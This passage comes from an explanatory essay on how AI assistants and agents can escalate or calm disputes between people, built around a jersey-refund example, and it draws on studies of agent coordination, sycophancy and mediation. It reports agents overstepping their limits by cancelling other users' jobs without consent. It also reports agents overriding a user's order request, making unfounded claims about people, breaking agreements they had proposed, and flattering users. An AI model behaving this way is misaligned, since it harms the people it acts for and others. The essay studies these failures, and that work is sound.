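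When people explained the employee's behaviour in their own words, they mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of answers, depending on what the employee did. Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google, mentioned it in at most 1%. When Wu and Shi added one sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's rate rose to between 55% and 93%. It was 7% or less when the added sentence was about moving an armchair instead.

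In a related story about a doctor, four recent Claude models also rated the whistleblower's wish to harm lower than people did. So the models that later suspect sabotage can belong to the same family as models that give strangers the benefit of the doubt. The evidence they have may explain the difference. The whistleblower's story doesn't suggest malice until someone adds a grudge, while an agent whose work keeps disappearing has a reason to suspect malice from the start.

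An assistant in a dispute also starts with such a reason, because its user supplies one. The jersey buyer is unlikely to describe the seller neutrally, and will mention the wrong shirt, the bad review and the accusation of lying. If Wu and Shi's result also holds for disputes, an assistant's interpretation factor could be below 1 for a message on its own and well above 1 for the same message with the user's story attached. However, the models may have been kinder to a whistleblower, who is a sympathetic figure, than they would be to someone accused of cheating.

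An agent's role may add to the effect. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports that language models, like people, tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for someone else's. If assistants reasoned this way on their users' behalf, the buyer's assistant would attribute the buyer's rude message to stress and the seller's to dishonesty, and the seller's assistant would do the reverse.

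### Knowing what the other agent wants

The agents in Anthropic's experiment made peace when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. This doesn't prove that the realisation ended the fighting, since an agent inclined to make peace may also be more likely to ask questions.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested the value of such knowledge more directly. In its game, two agents buy resources from a common pool for private projects. Each can send up to five messages before they order. If they order more of a resource than the pool contains, neither gets anything. Each game has four rounds, and Yao and colleagues varied how much the agents' projects conflicted.

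When the projects conflicted most, pairs of agents that could talk earned 63% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18% for pairs that could not. A language model that rated the transcripts found threatening language in only 2.4% of rounds, which again suggests that much of the hostility in Payne's games came from the setting.

Yao and colleagues then revealed each agent's projects to the other before the conversation began, in 120 games with one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents asked for too much in 8.1% of rounds, down from 12.3%, and their joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum. With the most conflicting projects and the same partner in every round, the joint reward rose from 78.1% to 89.0%. According to the ratings, the agents misunderstood each other's situation in 1.0% of rounds, down from 37.5%.

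Yet the agents broke their agreements almost as often, in 13.8% of rounds compared with 14.8% before. In some cases an agent proposed a division, got the other's consent, and then worked out a new plan that ignored its own proposal. Yao and colleagues think the agents failed to connect what they had promised with what they then did. A seller treated this way would probably think the other side had lied. So even two assistants that understood each other's aims perfectly could give their users a new grievance.

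Sharing a user's aims is also different from sharing the user's limit. In the resource game, each agent gained from knowing which projects the other was pursuing, because they could avoid asking for the same things. In Liu's simulations, agents that revealed the limit lost the whole gain. The jersey buyer's assistant might safely explain that the bad review bothers the buyer more than the money does, without revealing the lowest refund the buyer would accept.

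### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent, as in these disputes, with having one *coordinator* act for every user. It tested five models in 77 scenarios, spread over four kinds of task. The separate agents, which could usually send each other messages, got worse results for the group in all four tasks, although the gap varied with the model and disappeared in some conditions.

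In one task, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. Paliskara and colleagues scored each group by the value of the work it finished, as a percentage of the best possible. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64% and the separate agents 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Agents that couldn't communicate reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

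Much of the damage came from agents that did nothing. As the groups grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted dropped from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, stopping or cutting back another user's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher for the group, so judging a dispute by its total outcome can miss the harm to a researcher whose experiment was cancelled.

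In another task, assistants placed a shared food order or booked lodgings for a group, and one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The separate agents failed because the one placing the order often did so before reading its messages. Somebody had sent it the request in 94% to 99% of the completed runs with separate agents, but it had read the request before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs.

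This could look like contempt to the user who asked for a side dish and got a full meal. It resembles the misread messages in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's models, except that nobody read the message. The agents also edited the order against the user's request in most runs, and in more than half of the Claude runs they made unfounded claims about people. Opus 5, one of the two Claude models tested, identified these claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

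The fixes that worked were specific to each task:

- **Shared computing budget.** An extra agent with no jobs of its own directed the others, while each user kept a separate agent. When its instructions told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than with the coordinator.
- **Group orders and bookings.** A technical block stopped an agent from placing an order until it had read its messages. In repeats of runs that had failed, Opus 5 then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% for a plain repeat. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Written rules against overruling others helped less, and letting only one agent place the order made hardly any difference.
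- **Urgent appointments at a full clinic.** Better instructions to the patients' own agents, mainly to insist on a same-day visit, raised the success rate for Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator managed 84.3%.

The clinic result is relevant to user-loyal assistants because it shows that giving each party its own agent need not be worse than having them share one. More communication did not always help there either, as Opus 5 agents succeeded more often when they could not message each other, perhaps because they still had access to shared patient notes.

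None of these users had wronged another, and a good compromise was usually available. The smallest groups had four members, so assistants may be less likely to fail to act because they leave a problem to someone else when only two face each other. Unread messages and invented claims are more likely to carry over, since either could occur in a refund dispute. A coordinator is also harder to introduce once people are in conflict. Colleagues who share a budget might accept one agent for everybody, but a buyer who suspects fraud may not want to share one with the seller.

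### Which model is on the other side

Models differed widely in nearly all of these experiments. One model never walked away from the jersey dispute, while another walked away more than half the time. Some agents cancelled other people's jobs several times in a run, while others never did. The outcome of a buyer's dispute could therefore depend on which product the seller uses. In the message-by-message illustration, a calm assistant on one side limits the harm from a reactive one on the other. The jersey simulations and Anthropic's experiment couldn't test this because they paired each model with copies of itself.

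Copies of the same model may also be an unusual case. Anthropic found that agents based on the same model often make the same choice at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all adopted the same strategy and defected together, which hurt them all. This resembles the linked errors that push two tit-for-tat players straight into mutual defection. In the game by Yao and colleagues, pairs of different models did better than pairs of copies when goals conflicted most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini earned 79.8% of the best joint reward together, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each played a copy of itself. Two people who use the same popular assistant might miss out on that advantage.

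In mixed pairs, the side with the weaker agent can lose money. According to Stanford HAI's article *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's tended to pay about 2% more. That is trivial on a $75 refund, but it would give a company that handles thousands of complaints a reason to buy the stronger agent. The article also describes an agent that bought an iPhone for $900 for a user who had hoped to spend $500, so a user can lose more from their own agent's mistakes than from facing a stronger agent.

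In these experiments, the grievance is whatever the prompt contains, and no user reads the exchange, gets angrier and changes the instructions. The negotiations simulated by Pan and colleagues suggest that this could matter, since agents bargained harder when they could consult a user. A real buyer might open the app after twenty automatic messages and find an apology or a threat they never meant to make, but none of these experiments measured what the buyer would then tell the assistant to do.

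## Assistant behaviours that could reduce escalation

A buyer who discovers that their assistant has sent an unintended threat can do little except apologise. The assistant could have prevented the threat without taking the seller's side. It can reduce hostility when interpreting the seller's message, advising the buyer, drafting a reply and sending it. A loyal assistant also has to leave the buyer with a fair chance of getting the $75 back.

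### Interpreting a hostile message

When the seller writes "Now you are lying," an assistant could tell the buyer that the seller may be trying to intimidate them or may honestly believe the accusation. It could also separate what the seller wrote from guesses about motive. The seller denies having had a Kobe Bryant jersey, but the buyer can only guess whether that denial is dishonest.

Giving the buyer two interpretations of the seller's behaviour is safer than giving only a charitable one, which may be wrong and leave the buyer unprepared if the seller is cheating. *ASIDE* cites research in which imagining another person's perspective made people more confident that they understood it, but no more accurate. It also points out that help based on one person's account keeps that person's framing. An assistant that asks the buyer to imagine the seller's feelings therefore gets no new information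 about the seller. It would get more from the listing, the screenshot and the seller's messages, which the buyer can paste in.

The assistant should also say that it has heard only one side. Users would probably stop noticing a standard disclaimer, so it would help to name the fact that could change the answer, such as "If the listing didn't mention a player, your claim is much weaker." This gives the buyer a specific doubt, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, doubt about who started a conflict helps to end it.

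### A test of nonviolent communication

Marshall Rosenberg developed *nonviolent communication* as a method for reducing conflict. Speakers describe what happened without judging it, say how they feel, identify the need behind the feeling and make a request that the other person is free to refuse. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) turned these ideas into a system prompt, the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation begins.

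Under the prompt, the assistant must not speculate about other people's motives or assume bad faith. It acknowledges the user's feelings without endorsing blame, offers options instead of orders, and asks questions before giving advice if important details are missing. It must also avoid dividing people into right and wrong, never encourage public shaming, and be cautious about recommending confrontation.

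To test the prompt, Sun and colleagues had language models play both the assistant and an upset user. The user opened with a complaint about a conflict at work, at home or in the community, and the two talked for five turns. Three small open models played the assistant, each with an ordinary prompt and with the new one. Two smaller models and Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the assistants, played the user. Sun and colleagues ranked the simulated users by how hard they were to calm down, but did not instruct any of them to be stubborn. The larger models held on to their opening complaint for longer.

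Each combination ran 500 times. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the change in the user's hostility on a scale from −2 (new hostility or a refusal to communicate) to +2 (joint problem-solving or regained composure). The table gives the share of conversations with a negative score, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the new one.

| Assistant | Least resistant user | Medium | Most resistant user |
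|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% → 2.8% | 26.0% → 20.0% | 64.4% → 56.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.6% → 1.2% | 34.6% → 31.0% | 70.0% → 62.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.8% → 1.4% | 18.4% → 17.6% | 83.8% → 76.4% |

Escalation fell in all nine combinations, though Mistral's small drop with the medium user could be chance. It fell by about eight percentage points with the most resistant user, but more than half of those conversations still escalated and the average score stayed negative. For Llama and Qwen, most of the improvement came from conversations that stalled instead of getting worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same conversations as a check, and its scores showed somewhat larger drops of 9 to 12 points with this user.

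A few paragraphs of instructions had a modest effect on simulated people. The judges read the whole conversation, so the assistant's gentle wording may have influenced how they rated the user. Sun and colleagues give the example of a manager who is furious about an employee's missed deadline, and write that the ordinary assistant's practical suggestions led to threats of "consequences". But in the abridged transcripts they print, only the manager whose assistant had the new prompt mentions consequences, and the two managers sound about equally angry.

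The experiment also ends before anyone writes to the employee, so it doesn't show whether the employee would have received a kinder message. It does show that an assistant's manner can affect how angry its user is at the end of a chat, which is one part of reactivity.

### Questions that test the user's case

Mediators often talk to each party alone before a joint meeting, to find out what that person wants and prepare them to hear the other side. This stage is called *pre-mediation*. The mediator is then in much the same position as a user's assistant, since both have heard only one account. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared an AI with professional mediators at this task.

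In one study, 38 students each played one of three roommates who disagreed about chores, quiet hours and guests. For eight to ten minutes, 20 of them talked to a mediator built on GPT-4o and 18 talked to a human mediator. In both groups, trust in the mediator rose by about two thirds of a point on a five-point scale, and confidence in a good outcome for everyone also rose.

Affirming content appeared in 36.6% of the AI's messages and 18.9% of the human mediators' messages, and users often commented that the AI was "too positive". Students rated how important each of the three issues was to them before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 points in the AI group and fell by 0.36 in the human group. Bergen and Kraus interpret this as positions hardening with the AI and softening with the humans.

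The pattern fits the larger experiments on sycophancy, but it is weak evidence by itself. Bergen and Kraus report no significance test for the importance ratings, and the groups were small. A higher rating can also mean someone has worked out what they care about. The AI group felt better prepared to stay true to their principles, which a loyal adviser might consider a success.

The system already had a second module that reviewed every message before the user saw it, but this safeguard rejected only 2.6% of messages. One sympathetic sentence is harmless, so most messages passed, and the excess sympathy appeared only over the whole conversation. An assistant that checks its drafts one at a time could miss sycophancy in the same way.

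For a second study, with 22 new students, Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions to add friction. They told the AI to challenge vague answers and to affirm a statement only if doing so would help in the coming negotiation. The AI asked questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" It also asked students how likely they were to get what they hoped for and what their backup plan was. The researchers gave the reviewing module stricter rules, and it intervened in 22.2% of messages. Affirmation fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human level.

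Bergen and Kraus do not report whether positions still hardened, the problem the redesign was meant to fix. They also did not have the students negotiate. The second study shows that instructions can halve an assistant's flattery, but we don't yet know how less flattery would affect a settlement.

Both versions of the AI also asked what the student wanted. In the first study, the AI's estimates of the students' preferences had a 36% smaller error than the human mediators' estimates. For an assistant in a dispute, understanding what people want may be as valuable as a gentle tone. A buyer who demands $75 may care most about removing the bad review, and an assistant that finds this out can propose a trade the buyer hadn't considered.

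### When advice to give way is believable

An assistant that recommends restraint has to persuade an angry user who may suspect it of being soft. Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that such advice is more credible from someone biased in the listener's favour.

The argument is about a mediator who tells one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Argentina knew that Haig sympathised with Britain and didn't believe it. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, gave Serbia a similar warning about NATO. Russia was close to Serbia, and Serbia's leader accepted NATO's terms.

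Even a neutral mediator has a reason to exaggerate a threat if they only want peace. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a buyer threatens to report the seller unless the refund goes up by $25. A report would cost the seller $60 in time and lost business. The seller's adviser has some idea of whether the buyer means it. If the buyer seems serious, the chance of a report after a refusal is 60%, and if the buyer seems to be bluffing, it is 10%. The seller should pay $25 to avoid an expected loss of $36, but not to avoid one of $6. An adviser who only wants peace therefore has a reason to say the buyer seems serious in both cases, so that the seller pays.

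Suppose the adviser also counts a report as a loss of 60, and gives each dollar the seller pays a weight of w. The adviser will want the seller to pay only when the buyer seems serious if:

0.1 × 60 < 25w < 0.6 × 60

0.24 < w < 1.44

When w is 0, the adviser cares only about avoiding a fight and says "the buyer is serious" every time, so a seller who knows this learns nothing from the warning. When w is 1, the adviser wants what the seller wants and has no reason to mislead. Above 1.44, the adviser is what Kydd calls "more royalist than the king". It cares more about the $25 than the seller does and urges refusal even when a report is likely.

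The mathematics of Kydd's model applies easily to an assistant that advises its own user. Kydd concedes in a note that the model may seem to depict an adviser, and replies that mediators often act like one. An assistant with a standing instruction to minimise escalation therefore has a credibility problem. If it recommends restraint in every dispute, its users should eventually ignore the recommendation, even when it is right. An assistant that sometimes says "they're bluffing, hold out for the full refund" gives its user more reason to listen when it recommends restraint.

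A flattering assistant behaves like the adviser above the upper limit, since it encourages its user regardless of the facts. Kydd mentions an older model by Randall Calvert in which advice is especially informative when it goes against the adviser's known bias. By that reasoning, a user should take it seriously when a chatbot that nearly always approves says "you should apologise".

Two of Kydd's conditions are harder for an assistant to meet. The user must know that the adviser is on their side, but most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees thought of AI as a neutral third party. The adviser must also know something about the opponent that the user doesn't. Kydd observes that good mediators are rare because people who know one side well tend to sympathise with it. Haig could judge British intentions, but his closeness to the British made him useless to Argentina. A buyer's assistant has the opposite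 problem, since it is on the buyer's side but its only information about the seller comes from the buyer. It can still add general knowledge, such as how the sales platform handles complaints or what a small claims court would want to see.

Evidence for the theory comes from conflicts involving states. Kydd cites a study in which conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones. In another study, of crises between 1918 and 1988, challengers did worse when the mediator was their ally, which is consistent with allies persuading them to give way. But a powerful ally can also offer rewards or make threats of its own, and an assistant can't. Nobody seems to have tested whether people accept advice to back down more readily from an assistant that has shown it will fight for them.

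### Drafting a reply to a threat

Negotiation researchers sort what people say in a dispute into three kinds. *Interests* are needs and concerns, as in "I understand you want this refund because of your nephew" (from *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*). *Rights* are appeals to rules or fairness, such as a seller's reference to a no-refund policy. *Power* covers threats and accusations. *Rehearsal* (2023), which describes a system for practising conflicts with a simulated opponent, notes that responding to rights or power with more of the same can make it very difficult to return to cooperation.

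Brett, Shapiro and Lytle (1998), in *Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiation*, tested three strategies for ending a spiral in which each side answers contention with contention. They found that communication could stop the spiral, and that negotiations with more of these exchanges tended towards extreme, one-sided results. The correlation doesn't show which came first, because a negotiator who is losing badly may also start to make threats.

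According to the Program on Negotiation's *How to Deal with Threats*, a follow-up article by Lytle, Brett and Shapiro (1999), *Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power to Resolve Disputes*, found that *process labelling*, or calling attention to what is happening in the conversation, was most effective when threats had already derailed a negotiation. *How to Deal with Threats* suggests saying "I don't consider threats very productive," then inviting the other side to look for solutions together. A counterthreat can also work if the sender turns to both sides' interests immediately afterwards.

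An assistant could easily draft either kind of reply, but labelling can go wrong. In the recording that Harrison Dupré describes, ChatGPT diagnosed one wife with "avoidance through boundaries", which gave the other a new accusation. A safer draft would describe what both sides are doing, such as "We've both started making threats, and we were only $25 apart."

The draft should also leave out the insult. *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution*, by Friedman, Anderson and colleagues, used data from online mediation and found that expressing anger made settlement less likely, partly because it drew an angry response. An assistant that removes the anger must keep the substance. The seller still needs an answer about the listing, and a specific offer gives them something to accept.

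### Holding back threats

Users who let an assistant send messages without review give up the last chance to notice a mistake. Requiring them to approve every message would restore that chance, but Zhu and colleagues found that players who kept the final decision often passed up good trades. Under a narrower rule, the assistant could send information and offers within agreed limits, but would need the user's approval for any message that contains a threat, an accusation or an ultimatum.

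The assistant would have to recognise such messages. The automatic labelling in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* scored 0.80 out of 1 for power statements, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. An assistant with that accuracy would miss some threats. Newer models may do better, but a sentence like "I'd hate for this to hurt your reputation" can be a threat or sincere concern, depending on who writes it.

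Asking for the user's approval may not help much if the user is still furious. Program on Negotiation's *Should You Ignore a Threat* recommends calling for a break immediately after hearing or making a threat. Similarly, an assistant could hold a threatening draft for an hour and then ask again, unless a deadline is close. It could also ask whether the buyer would really carry out the threat, because a failed bluff weakens the next demand.

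### The same demand in two versions

In the invented example below, the seller has just written "Now you are lying." The buyer tells the assistant, "I have a screenshot. I want my $75 back by Friday." Both assistants make that demand.

| Step | Inflaming assistant | Damping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting | "They know they cheated you, and they're trying to scare you off." | "They could be bluffing, or they may really think the listing named no player. I've only heard your side, so please show me the screenshot." |
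| Advising | "You're completely in the right. Don't back down." | "The screenshot supports you. Does the refund matter more to you than the review? What will you do if they say no?" |
| Drafting | "I have proof that you lied. Refund my $75 by Friday, or I'll post the screenshot everywhere and report you for fraud." | "Here is my screenshot of the listing, which says Kobe Bryant. Please refund the full $75 by Friday. I'll return the jersey, and we can both take down our reviews, as we agreed." |
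| Sending | Sends the message at once. | Shows the draft to the buyer and sends it after approval. |

The damping draft gives the seller evidence to examine and repeats the one point the buyer and seller already agree on. The seller can pay without admitting to fraud. The buyer can no longer surprise the seller with the screenshot later, but keeps the claim, the deadline and the option of a complaint. If the screenshot had not mentioned Kobe Bryant, the damping assistant would also have kept the buyer from making a false accusation.

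### Whether users would accept it

Most participants in the blind comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the sycophantic version, and an assistant can't calm users who have switched to a more flattering one. Bergen and Kraus's test of the redesigned system gives mixed evidence. Trust rose by 0.41 points with it and by 0.67 points with the original, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. But each group had only about 20 people, so the true effects could easily be the same.

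Students who used the redesigned version became significantly more confident about negotiating, while those who used the flattering version did not. Average confidence in the redesigned group rose from 3.68 to 4.41. Users may therefore accept difficult questions more readily when they are presented as preparation rather than criticism. A buyer who has an answer to "what if they refuse?" is better prepared for the dispute and can feel that the assistant is helping them win.

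### A calm user against a combative opponent

A seller who realises that threats always get a courteous answer might make more threats. According to an article from Columbia Business School, promises alone encourage exploitation, and people judge a counterpart more favourably for combining promises with threats than for making only promises.

The damping draft is partly protected from exploitation because its courtesy costs the buyer no money. Trying to calm the seller with concessions is more dangerous. *How to Deal with Threats* advises negotiators to show understanding but not to reward tirades, and generous tit-for-tat likewise forgives only some defections. An assistant could apply this by lowering the buyer's demand only in return for something, such as faster payment, and never in the message that answers a threat.

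Some opponents respond only to pressure. If the seller ignores the first message, the assistant might draft: "I think the site's dispute team would side with me, but I'd rather settle this between us." Lytle and colleagues found this kind of mixed reply effective, in which a show of strength is followed immediately by an offer to settle. Solutions based on interests often appear only after the parties have tested each other's power, so an assistant that avoids every confrontation could delay a settlement.

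Answering the seller's threats with threats is not a safe alternative, because Brett and colleagues associated reciprocated contention with one-sided results. Those results might favour a large company with lawyers, but they could be disastrous for a buyer with little leverage.

### When calming is wrong

Suppose a woman's partner texts her, "You'll regret it if you go out tonight," and she shows the message to her assistant. An assistant that looks for charitable readings might suggest he is anxious about being alone. If he has hurt her before, that reading is dangerous, and so is sending him a warm reply that asks about his needs.

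The prompt that Sun and colleagues tested offers some protection to someone leaving a violent partner, because it mentions differences in power and discourages direct confrontation, which could be dangerous. But it also states that the assistant's role is "not to judge who is right", and it suggests a mediated conversation instead. The scoring treats a refusal to communicate as significant escalation, even though silence may be the safest choice for this person. An assistant tuned to that score would learn to discourage silence.

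Trying to calm a dispute can also cause people to lose their rights. An employee whose employer has ignored three polite requests for unpaid wages needs something firmer than a more empathetic fourth request. Lytle and colleagues give guidance on when to use rights and power effectively, and the article from Columbia Business School lists three situations in which Brett and colleagues consider threats useful: to bring an unwilling party to the negotiating table, to move a deadlock towards settlement, and to make sure the other side keeps an agreement. "If I haven't received my wages by the 30th, I will file a claim" is such a threat, but it is also accurate information about what will happen next. An assistant should help to write it, and should mention any legal deadline before suggesting that the employee wait for tempers to cool.

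The prompt's ban on encouraging people to expose others has a similar drawback. It would stop the jersey buyer from posting the screenshot in anger, but if read strictly, it could also stop an honest review that warns other customers.

An assistant can't always tell these cases apart, because it has only the user's account, and the other person may deny the abuse, as several of Harrison Dupré's interviewees did. But it can ask whether the user is afraid of the other person. If so, it can stop offering kind explanations of the partner's behaviour and conciliatory drafts, and help the user reach a domestic violence service. It can do this without settling who is right or declaring that the partner is an abuser.

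## Platform designs that act on both sides of a dispute

The jersey buyer's assistant can soften what the buyer writes, but it can't control how the seller's assistant interprets it. A service that both people use can do more. The marketplace holds the original listing and both sides' messages. A messaging app can delay a message from either person, a court portal can collect the same information from both, and a company that supplies both assistants can set rules for both.

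Acting on both sides also has a larger effect than acting on one, because the loop gain is a product that includes both people's reactivity. The earlier pair with harsh assistants had a loop gain of about 1.37. A tool that cut one person's reactivity by 20% would lower the gain to about 1.10, and hostility would still grow without limit. Cutting both people's reactivity by 20% would lower the gain to about 0.88, and hostility would settle, though at a high level of about 16.

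### A mediator in the shared chat

A mediator, human or AI, can reduce the grievance by proposing a trade and reduce reactivity by giving both people the same calm account of the problem. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, by James Hale and Jonathan Gratch, tested this in September 2026 with the jersey dispute. In the experiment, 164 people played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. Each pair had no mediator, an AI mediator, or an untrained human mediator recruited online.

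The AI mediator used two models. After every message, a small model rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10, and if the score was above 7, a larger model wrote to both sides. Human and AI mediators could both see how much each party cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology.

With the AI mediator, 47% of disputes ended in a walkout, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. Each group had only 50 to 59 disputes, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. These results are therefore not good evidence that either kind of mediator prevented walkouts.

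The AI seemed to calm the sellers. GPT-4.1 scored the emotions in their messages, and the average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI intervened to 0.18 afterwards. The score did not fall significantly after human interventions. It also did not fall in the unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have intervened, which suggests that the sellers weren't just calming down after an outburst. But the score combined anger, sadness and fear, and GPT-4.1's fear ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings of the same messages (0.03, compared with 0.58 for anger). For anger alone, the difference between the groups was just short of statistical significance.

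The AI also suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message it proposed either a full refund for the returned jersey or a partial refund that let the buyer keep it, with changes to both reviews. A human mediator wrote only that both sides would "have to make some compromises". When the buyer and seller cared about different things, sellers did better with the AI mediator than with a human one. The two sides' combined gains were also higher with the AI, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

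An earlier study, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026), had more promising results for AI mediation. In it, 106 people compared an AI's intervention with a novice's in a recorded dispute over a jersey, without being told which was which. The AI's was chosen as more likely to help resolve the dispute by 71 people, and the novice's by 35. The disputants never saw either message, and may not have been persuaded by the one that onlookers preferred. Hale and colleagues also collected 98 live disputes with human mediators, and found better outcomes where the mediator behaved more as GPT-4o would have. This is a correlation, and some disputes may have been easier to mediate well.

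The September experiment had only one human disputant, so it missed part of the benefit if a calmer seller would have calmed a human buyer. Simulations with AI on every side are also limited because no party has feelings to calm. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that, in one such simulation, a mediator designed to notice emotional and communication problems raised consensus among competitive parties by 10.7%, compared with 7.0% for a generic mediator.

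Parties who share a mediator lose some privacy, because one system has information about what both of them want. The mediator also interrupts them. In the September experiment, the AI stepped in about seven times per dispute, which could irritate two people who were already close to a deal.

### Why a go-between can beat direct talk

A mediator who talks to each side privately can also choose what to pass on. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) showed mathematically that this selective sharing can prevent conflicts that direct talk can't, even if the mediator can't enforce anything.

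In a simplified example with invented amounts, two people dispute $100. Going to court would use up $30 and leave $70. Each person has either a strong case or a weak one, with equal probability, and only they know which. If their cases are equally good, the court gives each of them $35. If one is strong and the other weak, the strong one gets all $70. A strong party therefore expects to get $52.50 in court, and refuses an offer to split the $100 equally. A mediator asks each person in private how good their case is, then follows these rules:

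| What the two people report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes $50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes $70 for the strong party and $30 for the weak one 62.5% of the time, and $50 each otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes $50 each half the time, and otherwise quits, so they go to court |

Suppose the mediator proposes $50 each to a strong party without revealing whether the opponent is strong or weak. If everyone has reported honestly, the chance that the opponent is weak is three in seven. Going to court is then worth 3/7 × $70 + 4/7 × $35 = $50 on average, so the strong party has no reason to refuse.

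Weak parties have no reason to bluff either, because they get $43.75 on average whether they bluff or not. A bluffer gets more from a weak opponent but risks meeting a strong one and losing everything in court. The only pairs that go to court are half of those in which both parties are strong, or 12.5% of all pairs.

If the two parties told each other their strength directly, a strong party would always learn when the opponent was weak and would insist on $70. Bluffing would then earn more. To deter it, pairs who both claimed to be strong would have to go to court 80% of the time, which would raise the share of all pairs in court to 20%.

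The mediator must sometimes quit when both parties claim to be strong, because if it always proposed $50 each, every weak party would claim to be strong. A marketplace that judged its mediator by the number of settlements might drop this rule, and users would then have less reason to be honest. The benefit of mediation also depends on what kind of secret each side has. In the example, the buyer's screenshot affects what both sides would get from a ruling. Hörner and colleagues note that mediation had no advantage over direct talk in a related model where each side's secret was only how much a fight would cost it.

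The mediator in this theory is neutral, whereas Kydd argued that a biased adviser is more believable. The two results are compatible because Kydd's adviser knows something about the opponent that the listener doesn't, while this mediator knows only what the parties report. A platform could therefore use a loyal assistant to advise the buyer on whether to accept an offer, and a neutral mediator to handle what each side reports in confidence.

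Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the theory with a computer mediator that followed the best possible rules, and told participants what those rules were. As predicted, people were more honest with the mediator than with each other, and more willing to admit weakness. But people who used the mediator reached peaceful settlements no more often than those who communicated directly.

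One reason is that the solution is fragile. In the example above, suppose that one weak party in ten bluffs. A strong party who is offered $50 is then slightly more likely to face a weak opponent, so going to court is worth $50.28, and refusing the offer is better by 28 cents. Casella and colleagues found that participants' departures from the ideal strategy cost them little individually but led to much more conflict. An AI mediator that followed the rules perfectly might not prevent this, because the computer that mediated in this experiment already did so.

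Trust may be another condition. *When Does Mediation Work?*, a conference abstract by Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux, reports that a neutral mediator in a bargaining experiment did not consistently lead to more agreements, or to faster or fairer ones. In the preliminary results, people who trusted the mediator did reach more agreements. But people who trust a mediator may also be easier to bargain with, so trust itself may not have been the cause.

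### A confidential go-between after the deal

People may be more willing to share secrets once they have a deal that sharing can't harm. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this with 344 people who bargained in pairs over the sale of a web domain. An *information fiduciary* is a third party that receives private information and must not use it against the person who shared it.

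In half of the experiment, the pair's first agreement was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately after they reached an agreement, and a second AI agent read both interviews and wrote a revised deal. The revised deal replaced the original only if both people accepted it, so neither could be forced into a worse deal.

Both parties accepted the new deal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. The changes were mostly to other terms, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. Participants with the go-between rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for the others.

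People might be more open once the price is fixed. A buyer who urgently needs the domain hides this while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. After the price is fixed, the buyer can admit the deadline and may find that the seller also wants to finish quickly. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment on procurement auctions in which suppliers recommended the buyer's preferred location 94% of the time after winning, but 42% when asked beforehand.

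Older software for improving finished deals was much less successful. In one large study, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. Those systems required people to negotiate with each other again, while the AI go-between required only a short interview and a yes or no.

The acceptance rate doesn't prove that the new terms were worth much, since people may agree to a harmless clause about paperwork. The comparison group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed, or from hearing that the new deal was good for both sides. The experimenters had also told participants they weren't competing with each other for the bonus.

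This was also a sale, and the AI was used only after the bargaining was over, so it couldn't have stopped an escalation. In the jersey dispute, once the two had agreed on a $50 refund, it might help prevent another quarrel by settling who pays for postage and when each review comes down. Before any agreement, the buyer still has reason to hide the lowest refund they would accept, and a proposal can reveal a secret even if the AI never repeats it. If a new draft adds a Friday deadline, for example, the seller can guess who asked for it.

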